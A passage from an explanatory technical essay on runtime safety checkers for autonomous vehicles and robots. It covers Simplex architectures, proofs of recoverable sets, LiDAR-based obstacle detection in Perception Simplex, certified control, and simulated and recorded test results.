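| None | 28.7 m |
| The car may accelerate at 3 m/s² until the next decision | 29.5 m |
| The reading may be 1 m too long | 30.5 m |
| A wet road may halve the braking | 58.0 m |
| The obstacle may approach at 2 m/s until the car has stopped | 69.0 m |

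The assumption about the brakes matters far more than the others. If the designers assume a dry road and the road is wet, the proof is still valid but doesn't apply to the car in those conditions. If they always assume a wet road, the checker will often brake unnecessarily. The same formula also limits the car's speed based on its sensor's range.

*Formal Verification of Obstacle Avoidance and Navigation of Ground Robots* (Mitsch, Ghorbal and colleagues, 2016) proves similar conditions for robots that steer as well as brake. It uses a theorem prover, a program that checks every step of a proof. The proofs allow for reaction delays, limited sensor errors and imperfect brakes. The limits are symbols rather than numbers, so an engineer who fits a better sensor can enter a smaller error limit without repeating the proof.

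### What engineers have to verify

The theorem describes an ideal checker, and a real system can fall short of it in several ways. The checking code may calculate D incorrectly, for example by mixing up units. The switching logic may leave the driving software in control after the checker has rejected its command. A decision may also come late. If it takes 0.5 seconds instead of 0.1, a car travelling at 20 metres per second covers another 8 metres. The fallback also has to do what condition 2 requires on the actual vehicle, with the brakes it has.

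Engineers must also isolate the checker from the software it oversees. If both run on the same computer, the network could stop the checker by using up the processor's time or crashing the operating system. *The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS* (Mehmood, Sheikhi and colleagues, 2021) suggests running the unproved controllers on their own hardware and setting a time limit, so that a controller stuck in an endless loop counts as having given no answer.

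A group at NASA has turned the general argument into a reusable proof rule for uncrewed aircraft. Slagel, White and colleagues (2024), in *A Formal Verification Framework for Runtime Assurance*, proved the rule in the theorem prover PVS. A designer supplies the safety property, the condition under which the unproved controller may act, and a handover condition that should hold whenever the fallback takes over. The handover condition plays the part of R. The designer then has to prove three statements:

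1. At the start, the system is safe, and either the controller may act or the handover condition holds.
2. From any safe state, whatever the controller does between two checks, the system stays safe, and afterwards either the controller may continue or the handover condition holds.
3. From any state that meets the handover condition, the fallback keeps the system safe for as long as it runs.

The rule then guarantees the safety of the whole system. The designer only needs to know the unverified controller's physical limits, such as its maximum acceleration.

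In their example, a vehicle must stop before a line some way short of a wall, and it can accelerate and brake equally hard. The handover condition requires the vehicle to be no more than halfway to the line and slow enough to stop in the other half. If the line is 100 metres away and the vehicle can brake at 4 metres per second squared, it must be within the first 50 metres and travelling no faster than 20 metres per second. The proof attempt also showed that the time between checks must be limited, because the vehicle keeps moving between them. A companion paper by Slagel, White and colleagues, *A Verification Framework for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous UAS*, applied the rule to three drone examples and again found limits on the time between checks.

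These proofs concern a mathematical model of the system, and Slagel and colleagues leave aside the difficulties of deploying it in industry. The onboard program could still contain a mistake that the model doesn't. Mitsch and colleagues cite earlier work by others that closes part of this gap by proving that a C program correctly implements an obstacle-avoidance algorithm. That proof covered the code, but for the robot's physical motion the researchers gave only a pen-and-paper argument.

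Another way is to generate the checker from the proof. In *Safe and Resilient Practical Waypoint-following for Autonomous Vehicles*, Lin, Mitsch and colleagues (2022) used a tool called ModelPlex, which turns a verified model into a set of arithmetic conditions. Most of the proof is finished before the vehicle moves, so the on-board computer only has to put the current numbers into the conditions, which takes very little time. ModelPlex can also produce a check of whether the vehicle is moving as the model predicts. This check could in principle detect weaker braking on a wet road, but Lin and colleagues didn't use it in their experiments and assumed the model was accurate.

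### Checking the fallback while it runs

Condition 2 is easy to prove in advance for a fallback that brakes in a straight line, but much harder for one that has to steer several aircraft around one another. Black-Box Simplex, the design by Mehmood and colleagues, checks the fallback's plans one at a time instead of requiring a proof in advance.

At each step, the main controller proposes a command. The fallback then drafts a complete plan that begins with this command and ends with something the vehicle can do indefinitely, such as standing still. The checker simulates the plan. If the plan is safe, the checker stores it in place of the old one, and the vehicle carries out the new plan's first command. If the plan is unsafe, or the check takes too long, the vehicle carries out the next command of the stored plan.

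The safety proof is again by induction. The store holds a safe plan at the start, and the checker replaces it only with another safe plan, so the vehicle always has one to follow. This is true even if both the main controller and the fallback produce nonsense.

A checker that rejected every new plan would also satisfy this theorem, so Mehmood and colleagues proved a second one. Under the second theorem, the vehicle always follows the main controller if the controller proposes only commands from which a safe plan exists, the fallback always finds such a plan, and the checker accepts every safe plan. These conditions are hard to meet in practice, and a fallback that misses safe plans will cause false alarms.

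In simulated tests of the design, neural networks controlled groups of F-16s that had to cross a circle to the opposite side. In one test with 15 aircraft, the networks alone caused a collision. With the checker, all 15 got across and stayed at least 1,500 feet apart, in a manoeuvre that resembled a roundabout.

The fallback is no longer in the trusted base, but the checker is more complicated. It must predict the motion of 15 aircraft in real time with an accurate model, whereas the checker for a braking car only had to compare two distances.

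### Handing control back

In early Simplex systems, the fallback stayed in control until a person switched the main controller back on. This is inconvenient when, for example, a car has braked for a truck that has since driven away. But a checker that returns control as soon as it is safe may switch back to the fallback a moment later, making the car lurch. Hobbs and colleagues note that rapid switching can also wear out the machinery.

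In *Neural Simplex Architecture* (2019), Phan, Grosu and colleagues describe a design with a stricter condition for returning control to the network than for taking it away. They tested it on a simulated rover with a top speed of 0.8 metres per second, whose fallback starts by braking to a stop. At top speed, the fallback takes over if the next command would bring the rover within 0.41 metres of an obstacle. The fallback can return control once the nearest obstacle is at least 0.81 metres away, which guarantees that the network will keep control for at least a few steps. The choice of this second distance doesn't affect safety, because the checker still examines every command after the network resumes control.

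While the fallback drives, Neural Simplex retrains the network, with a large penalty for commands the checker would reject. The rover switched to its fallback in 456 of 10,000 runs. Phan and colleagues then compared the original and retrained networks on 1,000 new starting positions. Retraining cut the number of runs with a rejected command from 100 to 8 and raised the number that reached the target from 865 to 970. The obstacles were in the same places throughout, so these figures don't measure how much retraining would help in new surroundings.

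The penalty was essential in an experiment on balancing a rod. Phan and colleagues trained some networks behind a checker that replaced every bad command with a good one, so the networks learned only from good commands. These networks proposed an unrecoverable command in all 1,000 test runs, while networks that received the penalty never did. A checker that corrects commands during training can therefore keep a network from learning to avoid bad ones. *A Barrier Certificate-based Simplex Architecture for Systems with Approximate and Hybrid Dynamics* (2022) nevertheless recommends retraining on the fallback's commands, because this takes fewer resources and needs no simulation.

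### Altering a command instead of replacing it

Simplex switches abruptly from the proposed command to the fallback command. A filter instead makes the smallest change to the proposed command that keeps the system safe. Hobbs and colleagues call this method active set invariance filtering.

For the car, define the margin h as the distance to the truck minus the braking distance:

h = d − v²/(2a)

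The car is in R as long as h is not negative. The filter lets the margin shrink, but more slowly as it gets smaller. For instance, it may require that h never shrinks faster than kh metres per second, where k is a number the designer chooses. If u is the car's acceleration, with braking negative, h changes at the rate −v − vu/a, and the requirement becomes

u ≤ a(kh/v − 1)

Suppose k = 1 and the same car is travelling at 20 metres per second. When the truck is 46.7 metres away, the margin is 20 metres and the limit on u is zero, so the car may hold its speed but not accelerate. If it were still at that speed at 36.7 metres, it would have to brake at half force, and at 26.7 metres at full force. When the truck is far away, the limit exceeds what the engine can deliver, so the filter changes nothing.

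The filter gives passengers a smoother ride, but it starts to intervene at 46.7 metres, while the Simplex checker does not intervene until 28.7 metres. A larger k makes the filter intervene later and more sharply. The inequality has to hold at every instant, so a computer that recalculates it every tenth of a second needs some extra margin, as before.

The Robotarium is a laboratory at Georgia Tech where anyone can run a program on a swarm of small robots over the internet. It uses such a filter to prevent collisions. Its operators can't inspect every program submitted, and users want their robots to follow their programs as far as possible.

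*Dynamic-Weighted Simplex Strategy for Learning Enabled Cyber Physical Systems* (2019) takes a weighted average of the two controllers' commands. This also avoids sudden changes, but the average of a safe command and a dangerous one may be dangerous. If the driving software commands acceleration at 3 metres per second squared and the fallback commands braking at 7.5, equal weights brake the car at only 2.25. The car would need 89 metres to stop from 20 metres per second. A blended design needs a proof that the weights shift to the fallback early enough.

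### When the fallback is itself a hazard

Condition 2 requires a fallback that is safe forever, and many systems have no obvious one. A fixed-wing aircraft, for example, can't stop in the air, but if it has enough room and fuel, it can fly in circles until a person finds a better solution.

In one of NASA's drone examples, an unproved controller flies the aircraft inside a circular area. When the aircraft leaves the area, the fallback turns it towards the centre and flies it straight back. Slagel and colleagues calculate that the fallback needs a ring of space around the area at least as wide as the distance the aircraft can fly between two checks plus twice its turning radius. An aircraft that flies at 30 metres per second, turns at 0.3 radians (about 17 degrees) per second and is checked every second needs a ring at least 30 + 2 × 100 = 230 metres wide.

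An insulin pump has an even weaker fallback. Phan and colleagues tested Neural Simplex on a simulated pump, where the only safe action after an excessive dose is to turn the pump off. Turning it off doesn't remove the insulin already in the body, so the checker has to reject a dose that would cause dangerously low blood sugar later, even if the patient's level is normal now.

Whether stopping a car counts as safe depends on what S contains. Mitsch and colleagues call a robot passively safe if it never collides while it is moving. A car that brakes to a halt in the fast lane of a motorway meets this definition even if a lorry then runs into it. Their stricter standard, passive friendly safety, also requires the robot to leave others enough room to avoid hitting it, given their reaction times and braking ability.

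Suppose a second car follows at the same 20 metres per second, with equally good brakes and a driver who takes 1.5 seconds to react. If the first car brakes at 7.5 metres per second squared, the second needs a gap of 30 metres to avoid hitting it. If the first car brakes half as hard, a gap of about 8.5 metres is enough, but the first car needs 55 metres of clear road ahead instead of 29. A gentler fallback therefore lowers the risk of being hit from behind, but it has to start much earlier, when it is less certain that the car needs to brake.

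The designers of the F-16 system gave a lot of weight to avoiding false alarms. Hobbs and colleagues list its requirements in order of priority: do no harm, do not interfere, prevent collisions. In a 1995 study, pilots flew towards the ground and pulled up when they felt they had to. The designers concluded from the results that a recovery would not be a nuisance if it started less than 1.5 seconds before the last possible moment. One pilot indicated that a single unnecessary pull-up would probably lead pilots to turn the system off.

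Designers of driving software face the same pressure. Lin and colleagues found that their simulated racing car often slightly violated its long-term safety condition, and that a cautious fallback that slowed the car each time would disrupt the driving. They therefore let the network continue as long as a short-term prediction showed no collision. This reduces unnecessary interventions but weakens the guarantee, because the prediction covers only a limited time and the induction needs a fallback that works indefinitely. Their recovery procedure may also fail, because it samples possible commands to find a safe state to return to and may not find one.

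Fallbacks can interfere with each other. Shivakumar, Torfah and colleagues (2020), in *SOTER on ROS*, simulated delivery robots with separate checkers for collisions, for leaving the permitted area and for low batteries. If more than one checker raised an alarm, the robot dealt with the collision first, then the boundary, then the battery. But a fallback that avoids a collision might push a robot over the boundary, so proving each checker and its fallback correct on its own doesn't prove the combination safe. Designers must either find one recoverable set that takes every hazard into account or accept that the robot will sometimes break a less important rule.

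### When the reported state is wrong

The theorem assumes that the state is known, and Phan and colleagues say that their controllers have access to the full state of the system. They add in a footnote that a partly hidden state can usually be reconstructed from past observations and actions, but that the process is error-prone. The proofs by Mitsch and colleagues allow for measurement errors, as long as the errors have a known limit.

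A missed truck is a different kind of error. If the network reports 200 metres of clear lane when the truck is 28 metres away, the checker compares 200 with 28.7 and passes the command. Condition 3 is about the car's real state, which is about to leave R, so the theorem doesn't apply. A bigger safety margin wouldn't solve this, because it would have to be 172 metres, and the car would then brake whenever it detected less than about 200 metres of clear road.

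Even the rover depends on such an assumption, although it measures distance with 32 simple sensors instead of a camera and a network. A sensor that detects nothing reports its maximum range of 2 metres, so a missed obstacle gives the same reading as an empty floor. The proof also assumes that no obstacle sticks out by more than a centimetre into the gap between two sensors' lines of sight.

To guard against bad data, the F-16 system does not act when a subsystem it relies on has failed. Otherwise, a failed navigation unit might lead it to roll the aircraft upside down and pull it into the ground. Hobbs and colleagues also describe checks for missing signals and for values outside a reasonable range. A false report of an empty lane would pass both checks, because the lane is usually empty.

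## Checkers with their own sensor and a simple algorithm

If the network falsely reports an empty lane, a checker that relies on that report will approve a motion that causes a collision. The checker therefore needs a distance to the nearest obstacle that doesn't come from the network. A second sensor can supply the raw data, but interpreting them with another deep network would again put an unproved network in the trusted base. Perception Simplex, designed by Bansal and colleagues, instead uses a LiDAR and a geometric algorithm simple enough that they could prove which obstacles it finds.

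### What a collision checker has to perceive

A driving network finds objects, classifies them and estimates their dimensions. A checker that only has to prevent collisions can skip most of this. *Verifiable Safety for Autonomous Vehicles*, a web page by the University of Illinois laboratory behind Perception Simplex, argues that combining these tasks is a hazard, because misclassifying an object can make the system lose track of it. The case of the pedestrian whom the software repeatedly reclassified and then ignored fits this description.

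Bansal and colleagues use elementary set theory to justify leaving out classification. A path avoids several obstacles if every point on it lies outside the area of road each one occupies, which is the same as lying outside their combined area. The checker therefore has to detect which ground is occupied, but it doesn't have to identify what occupies it or find where one obstacle ends and the next begins.

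The checker needs height only to decide whether something, such as an overhead sign, clears the roof of the car. It can also ignore a vehicle that is completely hidden behind a wall, since a car that avoids the wall avoids the vehicle too. If the checker places a truck too near, the car brakes early, but if it places the truck too far away, the car may brake too late, so the design needs a firm limit on overestimates of distance. The checker can then reduce each obstacle to a distance and a line on the road that the car must not cross.

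### Telling an obstacle from the road

A rotating LiDAR contains a vertical stack of lasers. The main LiDAR on the cars that recorded the Waymo Open Dataset, a public set of driving data, has 64 lasers. At each step of the rotation, the lasers measure a column of points that starts on the road near the car and continues outwards and upwards.

The checker uses Depth Clustering, an algorithm by Bogoslavskyi and Stachniss. It goes up each column and calculates the slope from each point to the next. The slope is zero on a flat road and 90 degrees on the back of a truck. Where the slope changes by more than a threshold, which Bansal and colleagues set at 10 degrees, the algorithm labels that point and every point above it in the column as part of an obstacle.

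Suppose a LiDAR sits 2 metres above a flat road and one of its beams meets the road 20 metres away. A box 10 centimetres tall stands 20.5 metres away. The next beam, which points 0.4 degrees higher, hits the box about 9 centimetres above the road. The line between these two points rises 9 centimetres over half a metre, a slope of about 11 degrees, so the algorithm detects the box.

If the box is half a metre further away, the same beam hits it only 5 centimetres up. The line then rises 5 centimetres over a metre, a slope of less than 3 degrees, so the algorithm classifies the box as road. To be detected at this distance, an obstacle would have to be about 20 centimetres tall, so that another beam also hits it.

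### Which obstacles the algorithm always finds

Bansal, Kim and colleagues, in *Verifiable Obstacle Detection*, turned this geometry into an exact rule, their Theorem 1. The algorithm detects an upright obstacle on a flat road if and only if one of two conditions holds:

1. At least two beams hit the obstacle.
2. Only one beam hits it, and the line from the last point on the road to that hit is steeper than the threshold.

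Two hits are enough for the algorithm to register a change in slope. The line between them is vertical, so its slope is 90 degrees. The line just before it, from the road to the lower hit, has a slope between 0 and 90 degrees. The slope therefore rises from 0 to 90 degrees in two steps, at least one of which must be 45 degrees or more. The theorem requires a threshold below 45 degrees, so the algorithm registers that step.

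Further results extend the rule to obstacles that lean, roads that change gradient, and obstacles whose lower edge is above the road, such as a car with 27 centimetres of ground clearance. Real sensors have small errors, about 2 centimetres for one common model, and two more theorems bound how much these errors can change the slopes.

As the example with the box shows, the minimum height that the algorithm is sure to detect goes up and down with distance. To get a rule that people can use, Bansal and colleagues draw a straight line above all the peaks. If an obstacle at distance x has height y, the algorithm always finds it when

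y ≥ ax + b

where a and b depend on the sensor and how it is mounted. They call this a detectability model. It is a specification of the kind that a network which reads camera images lacks, because it states in metres which obstacles the algorithm must find. For the Waymo sensor, the exact minimum height stayed below half a metre out to the sensor's full range of 75 metres in all the cases they plotted.

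### When the checker brakes

The checker compares its own list of obstacles with the network's. If the network has reported an object that covers an obstacle, the checker does not intervene. Otherwise, it calculates everywhere the obstacle could be during the time the car needs to stop, given the obstacle's position, speed and maximum acceleration. If this region overlaps the car's planned path, the checker applies the emergency brake.

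This gives less protection than the checker in the general theorem about checkers and fallbacks, which refuses every command that could take the car out of the recoverable set. Perception Simplex intervenes only when the network has missed something. Bansal and colleagues give the example of a deer that jumps in front of the car. If the network misses the deer, the checker brakes. Once the network reports the deer, the checker releases the brake, even if the car then hits the deer. They argue that hitting the deer may be better than colliding with another vehicle, and that the checker can't tell which is better. But this design leaves the planning software, which decides what to do about the objects the network reports, in the trusted base.

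### The safe speed

The guarantee also requires the car to drive slowly enough to stop within the distance at which the checker is sure to find an obstacle. Let D be that distance, less a safety margin. As before, a car at speed v with delay L and deceleration a needs vL + v²/(2a) to stop. Setting this equal to D and solving the quadratic equation for v gives the highest safe speed:

v = √((aL)² + 2aD) − aL

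Bansal and colleagues apply this to a simulated car that brakes at 7.5 m/s², with a delay of 0.01 seconds and a margin of 0.1 metres. The obstacle is the back of a saloon car, 0.75 metres high. They calculate a speed limit of 17.71 m/s, or 64 km/h. That limit implies that the car travels 0.18 metres during the delay and 20.9 metres while braking, so detection must be guaranteed at about 21 metres. The simulated LiDAR has a range of 100 metres, but its beams are too widely spaced to guarantee detection much further away than that.

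The delay of 0.01 seconds is optimistic. It is close to the measured average computing time, but the worst times for the checker's two parts add up to 0.048 seconds. A LiDAR also typically takes 0.1 seconds to complete a rotation, so it may take that long for a beam to reach an obstacle. With a total delay of 0.148 seconds, the limit falls to 16.7 metres per second.

A wet road matters more, because halving the braking strength lowers the original limit from 17.7 to 12.5 metres per second. Bansal, Zhao and colleagues (2023), in *Synergistic Perception and Control Simplex for Verifiable Safe Vertical Landing*, propose measuring the available braking instead of always assuming the worst. Their vehicle is an air taxi that descends onto a landing spot, with a LiDAR underneath and a fallback that stops and hovers. The control software continuously estimates how hard the aircraft can decelerate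 and passes the figure to the checker, which adjusts the safe speed. The detection rule is also simpler. The checker is sure to find an obstacle if every surface of it is at least twice as wide as the gap between neighbouring beams. With beams one degree apart, it can detect an object half a metre across from about 14 metres away.

Better sensors also raise the limit. The LiDAR in the car simulation has 32 beams spread over 41 degrees, while Waymo's has 64 over 20 degrees. If a checker detects every obstacle of half a metre or more within 75 metres, the same formula allows about 33 metres per second on a dry road, which is motorway speed.

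### Haze and fog

Air absorbs and scatters laser light. Over a distance R, the fraction of the power that gets through is e^(−σR), where σ is larger in murkier air. Bansal and colleagues assume that a LiDAR needs the same minimum fraction in all weather, which makes its maximum range inversely proportional to σ. They use typical σ values of 0.1 for clear air, 1 for haze and 10 for dense fog.

The table applies this rule of thumb to the simulated car, with the original delay and dry brakes.

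| Conditions | LiDAR range | Guaranteed detection of a 0.75 m obstacle | Highest safe speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clear | 100 m | 21 m | 17.7 m/s (64 km/h) |
| Haze | 10 m | 10 m | 12.1 m/s (44 km/h) |
| Dense fog | 1 m | 1 m | 3.6 m/s (13 km/h) |

The proof doesn't cover even the running pace that the formula gives in the last row, where the range is 1 metre. The algorithm needs at least one point on the road in front of the obstacle, but the lowest beam of this LiDAR meets the road 3.9 metres away, which is beyond that range.

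The rule is probably too pessimistic about range. A laser pulse spreads out and weakens even in clear air, so murkiness accounts for only part of the 100-metre limit, and making the air ten times murkier should reduce the range by less than 90%. On the other hand, the rule ignores droplets that reflect the pulse back early and so look like an obstacle. The car also has to detect how thick the fog is before it can slow down accordingly, a task Bansal and colleagues leave to other methods.

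### The conditions behind the guarantee

The proof that the car avoids a collision needs more than a low speed. It assumes that:

- Every beam that hits a solid surface within range produces a measurable return. Rain, dust and smoke can prevent this, as can very dark, shiny or transparent surfaces and deliberate attacks on the sensor.
- The obstacle is too wide to fit between two steps of the rotation. For the Waymo sensor, this means about 17 centimetres at 75 metres. The simulated sensor turns in steps of one degree, so at 21 metres it can miss anything narrower than 37 centimetres, such as a post.
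- At least one beam meets the road before the obstacle. On the Waymo cars, the main LiDAR's first point on the road is 6.7 metres away, and closer obstacles need extra sensors mounted lower down.
- A regulation or safety policy sets the minimum height of the obstacles that the car must avoid.
- The obstacle is standing still or moving away.
- The brakes work as expected, and messages between the parts arrive intact and on time.

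A pedestrian who steps into the road or an oncoming car is therefore outside the guarantee, though the checker may still brake for them.

The proof also covers only the first stage of the algorithm, which separates obstacles from road. Depth Clustering then groups the points into objects and filters out noise. The theorems don't rule out that the filter removes a real obstacle, and the only evidence about these later stages comes from tests.

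### A test on recorded streets

Bansal and colleagues ran the full algorithm on 16 clear-weather scenes, chosen at random from 202 in one part of the Waymo dataset. The scenes included motorways, city traffic and residential streets with pedestrians, and contained 98,224 objects labelled by people. Removing objects closer than the first point on the road left 93,030, of which 7,565 posed a risk of collision.

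An automatic comparison matched 7,402 of the 7,565 with a detection. The researchers inspected the other 163 by hand and concluded that none was a missed obstacle. In 153 cases, they judged that the label was larger than the object or out of place, which made a correct detection appear to fall short. In the other ten, the algorithm had found the object but split it into two.

These 7,565 trials are far from independent, because the same vehicle appears in one frame after another. All ten split detections, for instance, were of a single vehicle. If the trials were independent, the result would show with 95% confidence that the algorithm misses fewer than one obstacle in 2,500. If each scene counts as one trial, 16 scenes without a miss show only that misses occur in fewer than 17% of scenes. The data support a bound somewhere between these two, and neither applies to rain or fog. The people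 who decided that 153 labels were wrong had also analyzed the algorithm, so an independent inspection of those labels would be useful.

The test also allowed larger distance errors than the speed calculation did. A detection counted as correct if it overestimated the distance by up to 10 centimetres plus 5% of the distance. At 21 metres, this allows an error of 1.15 metres, while the limit of 17.71 metres per second includes a margin of only 0.1 metres. Using the larger error as the margin lowers the limit to about 17.3 metres per second.

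### 2,400 simulated approaches

Bansal and colleagues then connected the checker to Apollo, Baidu's open-source driving software, in a simulator. Each run began with the car travelling at one of eight speeds, from 5 to 40 metres per second, and another vehicle in its path at one of ten distances, from 10 to 100 metres. They ran every combination ten times in each of three configurations, for 2,400 runs in all. In the first, Apollo drove without the checker. In the second, the car braked fully from the start of the run, the best any checker could do by braking. In the third, they deleted the obstacle from the network's output and relied on the checker to respond to it.

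At starting speeds below 17.71 metres per second, the checker's results were the same as those of immediate full braking, so relying on the checker to find the obstacle did not make the outcome worse. Collisions were still possible, because a car that starts 10 metres from the obstacle at 15 metres per second needs 15 metres to stop.

Above the limit, the checker had more collisions than immediate braking, as the theory predicts. It still stopped the car safely in some runs, partly because beams sometimes hit an obstacle beyond the guaranteed distance, and partly because false alarms made the car brake before the checker had detected the real obstacle.

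These runs support the design but test the limit only roughly, because the speeds rose in steps of 5 and the closest to 17.71 were 15 and 20. The obstacle was always a vehicle in the lane ahead, and the simulation left out the dirt and rain that affect a real sensor. Since the researchers caused the network's failures themselves, the runs also don't show how often a real network misses an obstacle, or whether the LiDAR is likely to miss it at the same moment.

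### False alarms and the next lane

The detectability model limits missed obstacles but not false alarms, which are the problem Jackson and colleagues would expect from a simple checker with its own perception.

In a later paper, *Synergistic Simplex*, the same group (Bansal, Yeghiazaryan and colleagues, 2026) showed that this problem does occur. They placed an obstacle in the lane next to the car's, close enough to look threatening, and again made the driving network miss it. With the network alone, the car finished all ten runs without a collision. With Perception Simplex, it finished only one and made an emergency stop in the other nine, although it could have driven past the obstacle.

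To fix this, the checker uses the network's estimate of lane positions. It brakes for an obstacle in the car's own lane, eases off the accelerator for one in an adjacent lane, and ignores anything further away. With this change, the car finished seven of the ten runs. When the obstacle was in the car's own lane, both versions of the checker prevented a collision in all ten runs, while the car crashed every time with the network alone.

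The drawback is that part of the network's output is back in the trusted base. If the network draws a lane line in the wrong place, the checker may assign a stopped truck to the next lane and only slow the car slightly. Bansal and colleagues reply that a car with faulty lane detection is dangerous anyway, because it may drift into oncoming traffic, and that every safety argument has to assume that some parts work, such as the brakes. They prove that the original guarantee still holds as long as lane detection is correct and doesn't depend on the obstacle detector.

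This reply is less convincing when lane detection and obstacle detection fail together, as the formulas of Bansal and colleagues show. Suppose, for illustration, that faulty lane detection causes an accident by itself with probability 0.1, that a missed obstacle does so with probability 0.9 if nothing intervenes, and that a lane fault misleads the new version's checker half the time. When both faults occur, the probability of an accident is 0.91 without a checker, 0.10 with Perception Simplex and 0.51 with the new version. Bansal and colleagues correctly treat this case as outside the guarantee of either design, but Perception Simplex would still have prevented most of the accidents. In their test system, the same network also produces both outputs from the same sensors.

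In the new design, the checker can also send the planning software the location of the missed obstacle before braking, and the planner may find a way around it. In a separate simulator, the car finished 29 of 39 runs this way instead of stopping in front of the obstacle. In the other 10, the planner didn't change lanes early enough.

### A rover in Pisa and a research car in Munich

Other groups have built checkers with their own LiDAR on physical vehicles, though without a proof like Theorem 1. Nesti, Salamini and colleagues (2025), in *The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety*, tested one on a small rover in their laboratory's corridors. The checker discards every point above the rover's height and reduces the rest to three distances, one straight ahead and one at 45 degrees on each side. As these distances shrink, it limits the rover to 1.5 metres per second, then to 1 metre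 per second, and then stops it.

When someone threw a cardboard box in front of the rover, the checker ordered a stop within its 0.1-second cycle. It also kept the rover under control when the researchers doubled the network's speed commands to imitate a cyberattack. The researchers set the distances by experiment because the wheels slipped on the smooth floor and the rover's braking was hard to predict. They made the side distances smaller than the front ones to avoid many unnecessary stops in a corridor 2 metres wide.

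The most recent design runs on a research car at the University of the Bundeswehr Munich. In *Corridor-Based Monitoring and Emergency Braking Decision for Automated Vehicle Safety*, Pan, Nenchev and colleagues (2026) gave the checker a low-mounted LiDAR and control of the brakes. It checks only for obstacles in the strip of road that the car's body will sweep over, so it ignores kerbs and parked cars outside it. The checker depends on the main driving software for the planned path.

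The shape of the strip matters in bends. In a simulation with an obstacle at the strip's outer edge, a simple slanted box detected the obstacle every time, but so late that 36% of the runs still ended in a collision. A strip traced from the car's two rear corners missed the obstacle in 58% of runs. A strip traced from all four corners detected it every time and prevented every collision. The team also used recordings from campus driving to check that the strip stays aligned with the car's path, but these recordings didn't test the braking.

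They tested the braking decision in simulation, at speeds from 3 to 30 km/h. When a vehicle ahead braked, the checker failed to react in 75 of 140,292 avoidable collisions, or 0.05%. When a pedestrian-sized target crossed the car's path, it failed to react in 24.2% of 34,663 avoidable collisions. It raised false alarms in 1.1% of the crossings that would have ended harmlessly.

Pan and colleagues chose to have the checker usually wait for several scans to agree before it brakes. This prevents needless stops but leaves too little time to brake for a crossing pedestrian. They expect the main software to handle most crossings and treat the checker as a last resort.

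The checker reacted in 75.8% of crossings, but this figure may overstate its benefit because it counts brake commands, not collisions avoided. Pan and colleagues report that a command came on average 0.35 seconds before the impact would have occurred. The simulated brakes do nothing for the first 0.2 seconds and then take time to build up force. In the time left, a car can stop only from a very low speed.

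## Checkers that test evidence the network supplies

A checker with its own LiDAR repeats part of the network's work with a simpler algorithm. Jackson and colleagues propose a different design, which they call certified control. The driving software, including its perception network, interprets the scene as usual but must also submit evidence that its proposed action is safe. The checker examines only this evidence. If the evidence is missing or inadequate, a simpler controller stops the car.

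The evidence comes in a certificate, which contains the proposed action, such as continuing at the current speed, and sensor readings that support the action. The sensor signs each reading cryptographically so that the driving software can't alter or invent one. Some certificates also contain an interpretation of the readings, such as where the lane lines run in a camera image. The designers work out in advance what a certificate must contain and why passing the checks implies safety.

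A LiDAR reading of 80 metres, for example, shows that the laser pulse's path was clear for 80 metres. Enough such readings, close together across the lane, rule out a large obstacle. Suppose the network has missed a truck 28 metres ahead. Every genuine reading in the truck's direction is about 28 metres. The checker rejects the certificate if the software includes these readings, because they show an obstacle that is too close, and also if the software omits them, because that leaves a gap in the coverage.

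This works because the certificate has to show that the road is clear. *Certified Perception for Autonomous Cars* (Guajardo, Bryan and colleagues, 2021) requires that confidence come from the presence of readings, never from their absence. A list of detected objects breaks this rule because an empty list could mean an empty road or a missed truck.

### Finding an answer and checking it

Certified control relies on the fact that checking an answer is often much easier than finding it. Someone factoring 1,022,117 by dividing it by each prime in turn would not succeed until the 169th prime, 1,009. Checking that 1,009 × 1,013 = 1,022,117 takes a single multiplication, and the person checking needn't trust whoever found the factors.

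Blum and Kannan (1995) applied this idea to software in *Designing Programs that Check Their Work*. Like a runtime checker in a car, their checkers test a program's answer to the input at hand rather than establishing that the program is correct on every input.

Some answers are hard to check. Suppose a program has to decide whether two diagrams of points and links are the same apart from the names of the points. If it answers yes, it can supply the matching between the points, which is easy to check, but checking a no seems to require trying every possible matching. Jackson and colleagues say that certified control may not work when checking is this hard, though random tests can help.

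In this example, the checker picks one of the two diagrams by tossing a coin, shuffles the names of its points, and asks the program whether the result matches the first diagram. If the diagrams differ, a correct program always answers yes for a shuffled copy of the first and no for a shuffled copy of the second. If they are the same, the shuffled copy doesn't reveal which one the checker picked, so a program that wrongly claimed they differ can only guess. Its chance of guessing correctly 20 times in a row is less than one in a million.

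Unlike Blum and Kannan's checker, which receives the whole problem as input, a car's checker has only sensor readings, so a certificate about the road can be no more reliable than those readings.

### Verifiable, tolerant and sensitive

Jackson and colleagues require a checker to be verifiable, tolerant (few false alarms) and sensitive (few missed hazards across a wide range of typical conditions). They chose this design because they think a checker that does its own perception can't be all three. A checker that only softens a collision it could have prevented is not sensitive enough.

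By this standard, the automatic emergency braking in many current cars is not sensitive, because it may brake too late. Responsibility-Sensitive Safety, a set of rules for keeping safe distances, can be both tolerant and sensitive, but it relies on the car's full perception system, which nobody can verify.

Jackson and colleagues' main example is snow. Suppose a simple checker brakes when more than a fixed share of the LiDAR readings in the lane come from within the stopping distance. Heavy snow might cause such readings in 15% of directions, and a motorcycle in 8%. The threshold has to be below 8% to detect the motorcycle on a clear day, but above 15% to avoid braking for snow on an empty road. Jackson and colleagues use thresholds of 10% and 90%, and say that the 90% threshold would cause false alarms in snow. Under a rule like the one above, however, it would cause hardly any false alarms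 and would miss nearly every obstacle.

A better checker would recognise snowflakes and ignore them, but then engineers would have to verify the algorithm that does so.

The LiDAR detector that Bansal and colleagues analysed shows that the claim is too general. A theorem about the detector and its results on recorded traffic show that it is both verifiable and sensitive in clear weather. Its tolerance is more doubtful, because the checker built on it often stopped for obstacles in the next lane.

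The theorem assumes that nothing in the air interferes with the beams, so it doesn't apply to the snow example. A snowflake close to the car would look like a sudden rise from the road, so the proved part of the algorithm would probably label it an obstacle. The noise filter that runs afterward might remove it, but the theorem doesn't cover that filter.

Part of the argument is about how much work it takes to verify a lot of code, and this part has become weaker. *Zero-Trust Formal Methods* (2026) describes AI agents that build formally verified checkers for the output of complicated solvers, so a snow filter with a few thousand lines of code may no longer be too large to verify. But a proof would still need a specification, in this case a definition of snow that doesn't depend on the program. Richmond (2020), in *"Certified Control" Safety Architecture for Autonomous Vehicles*, a thesis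 on the LiDAR part of the project, found her snow filter hard to tune and noted that such a definition would be difficult to formulate.

### A certificate for an empty lane

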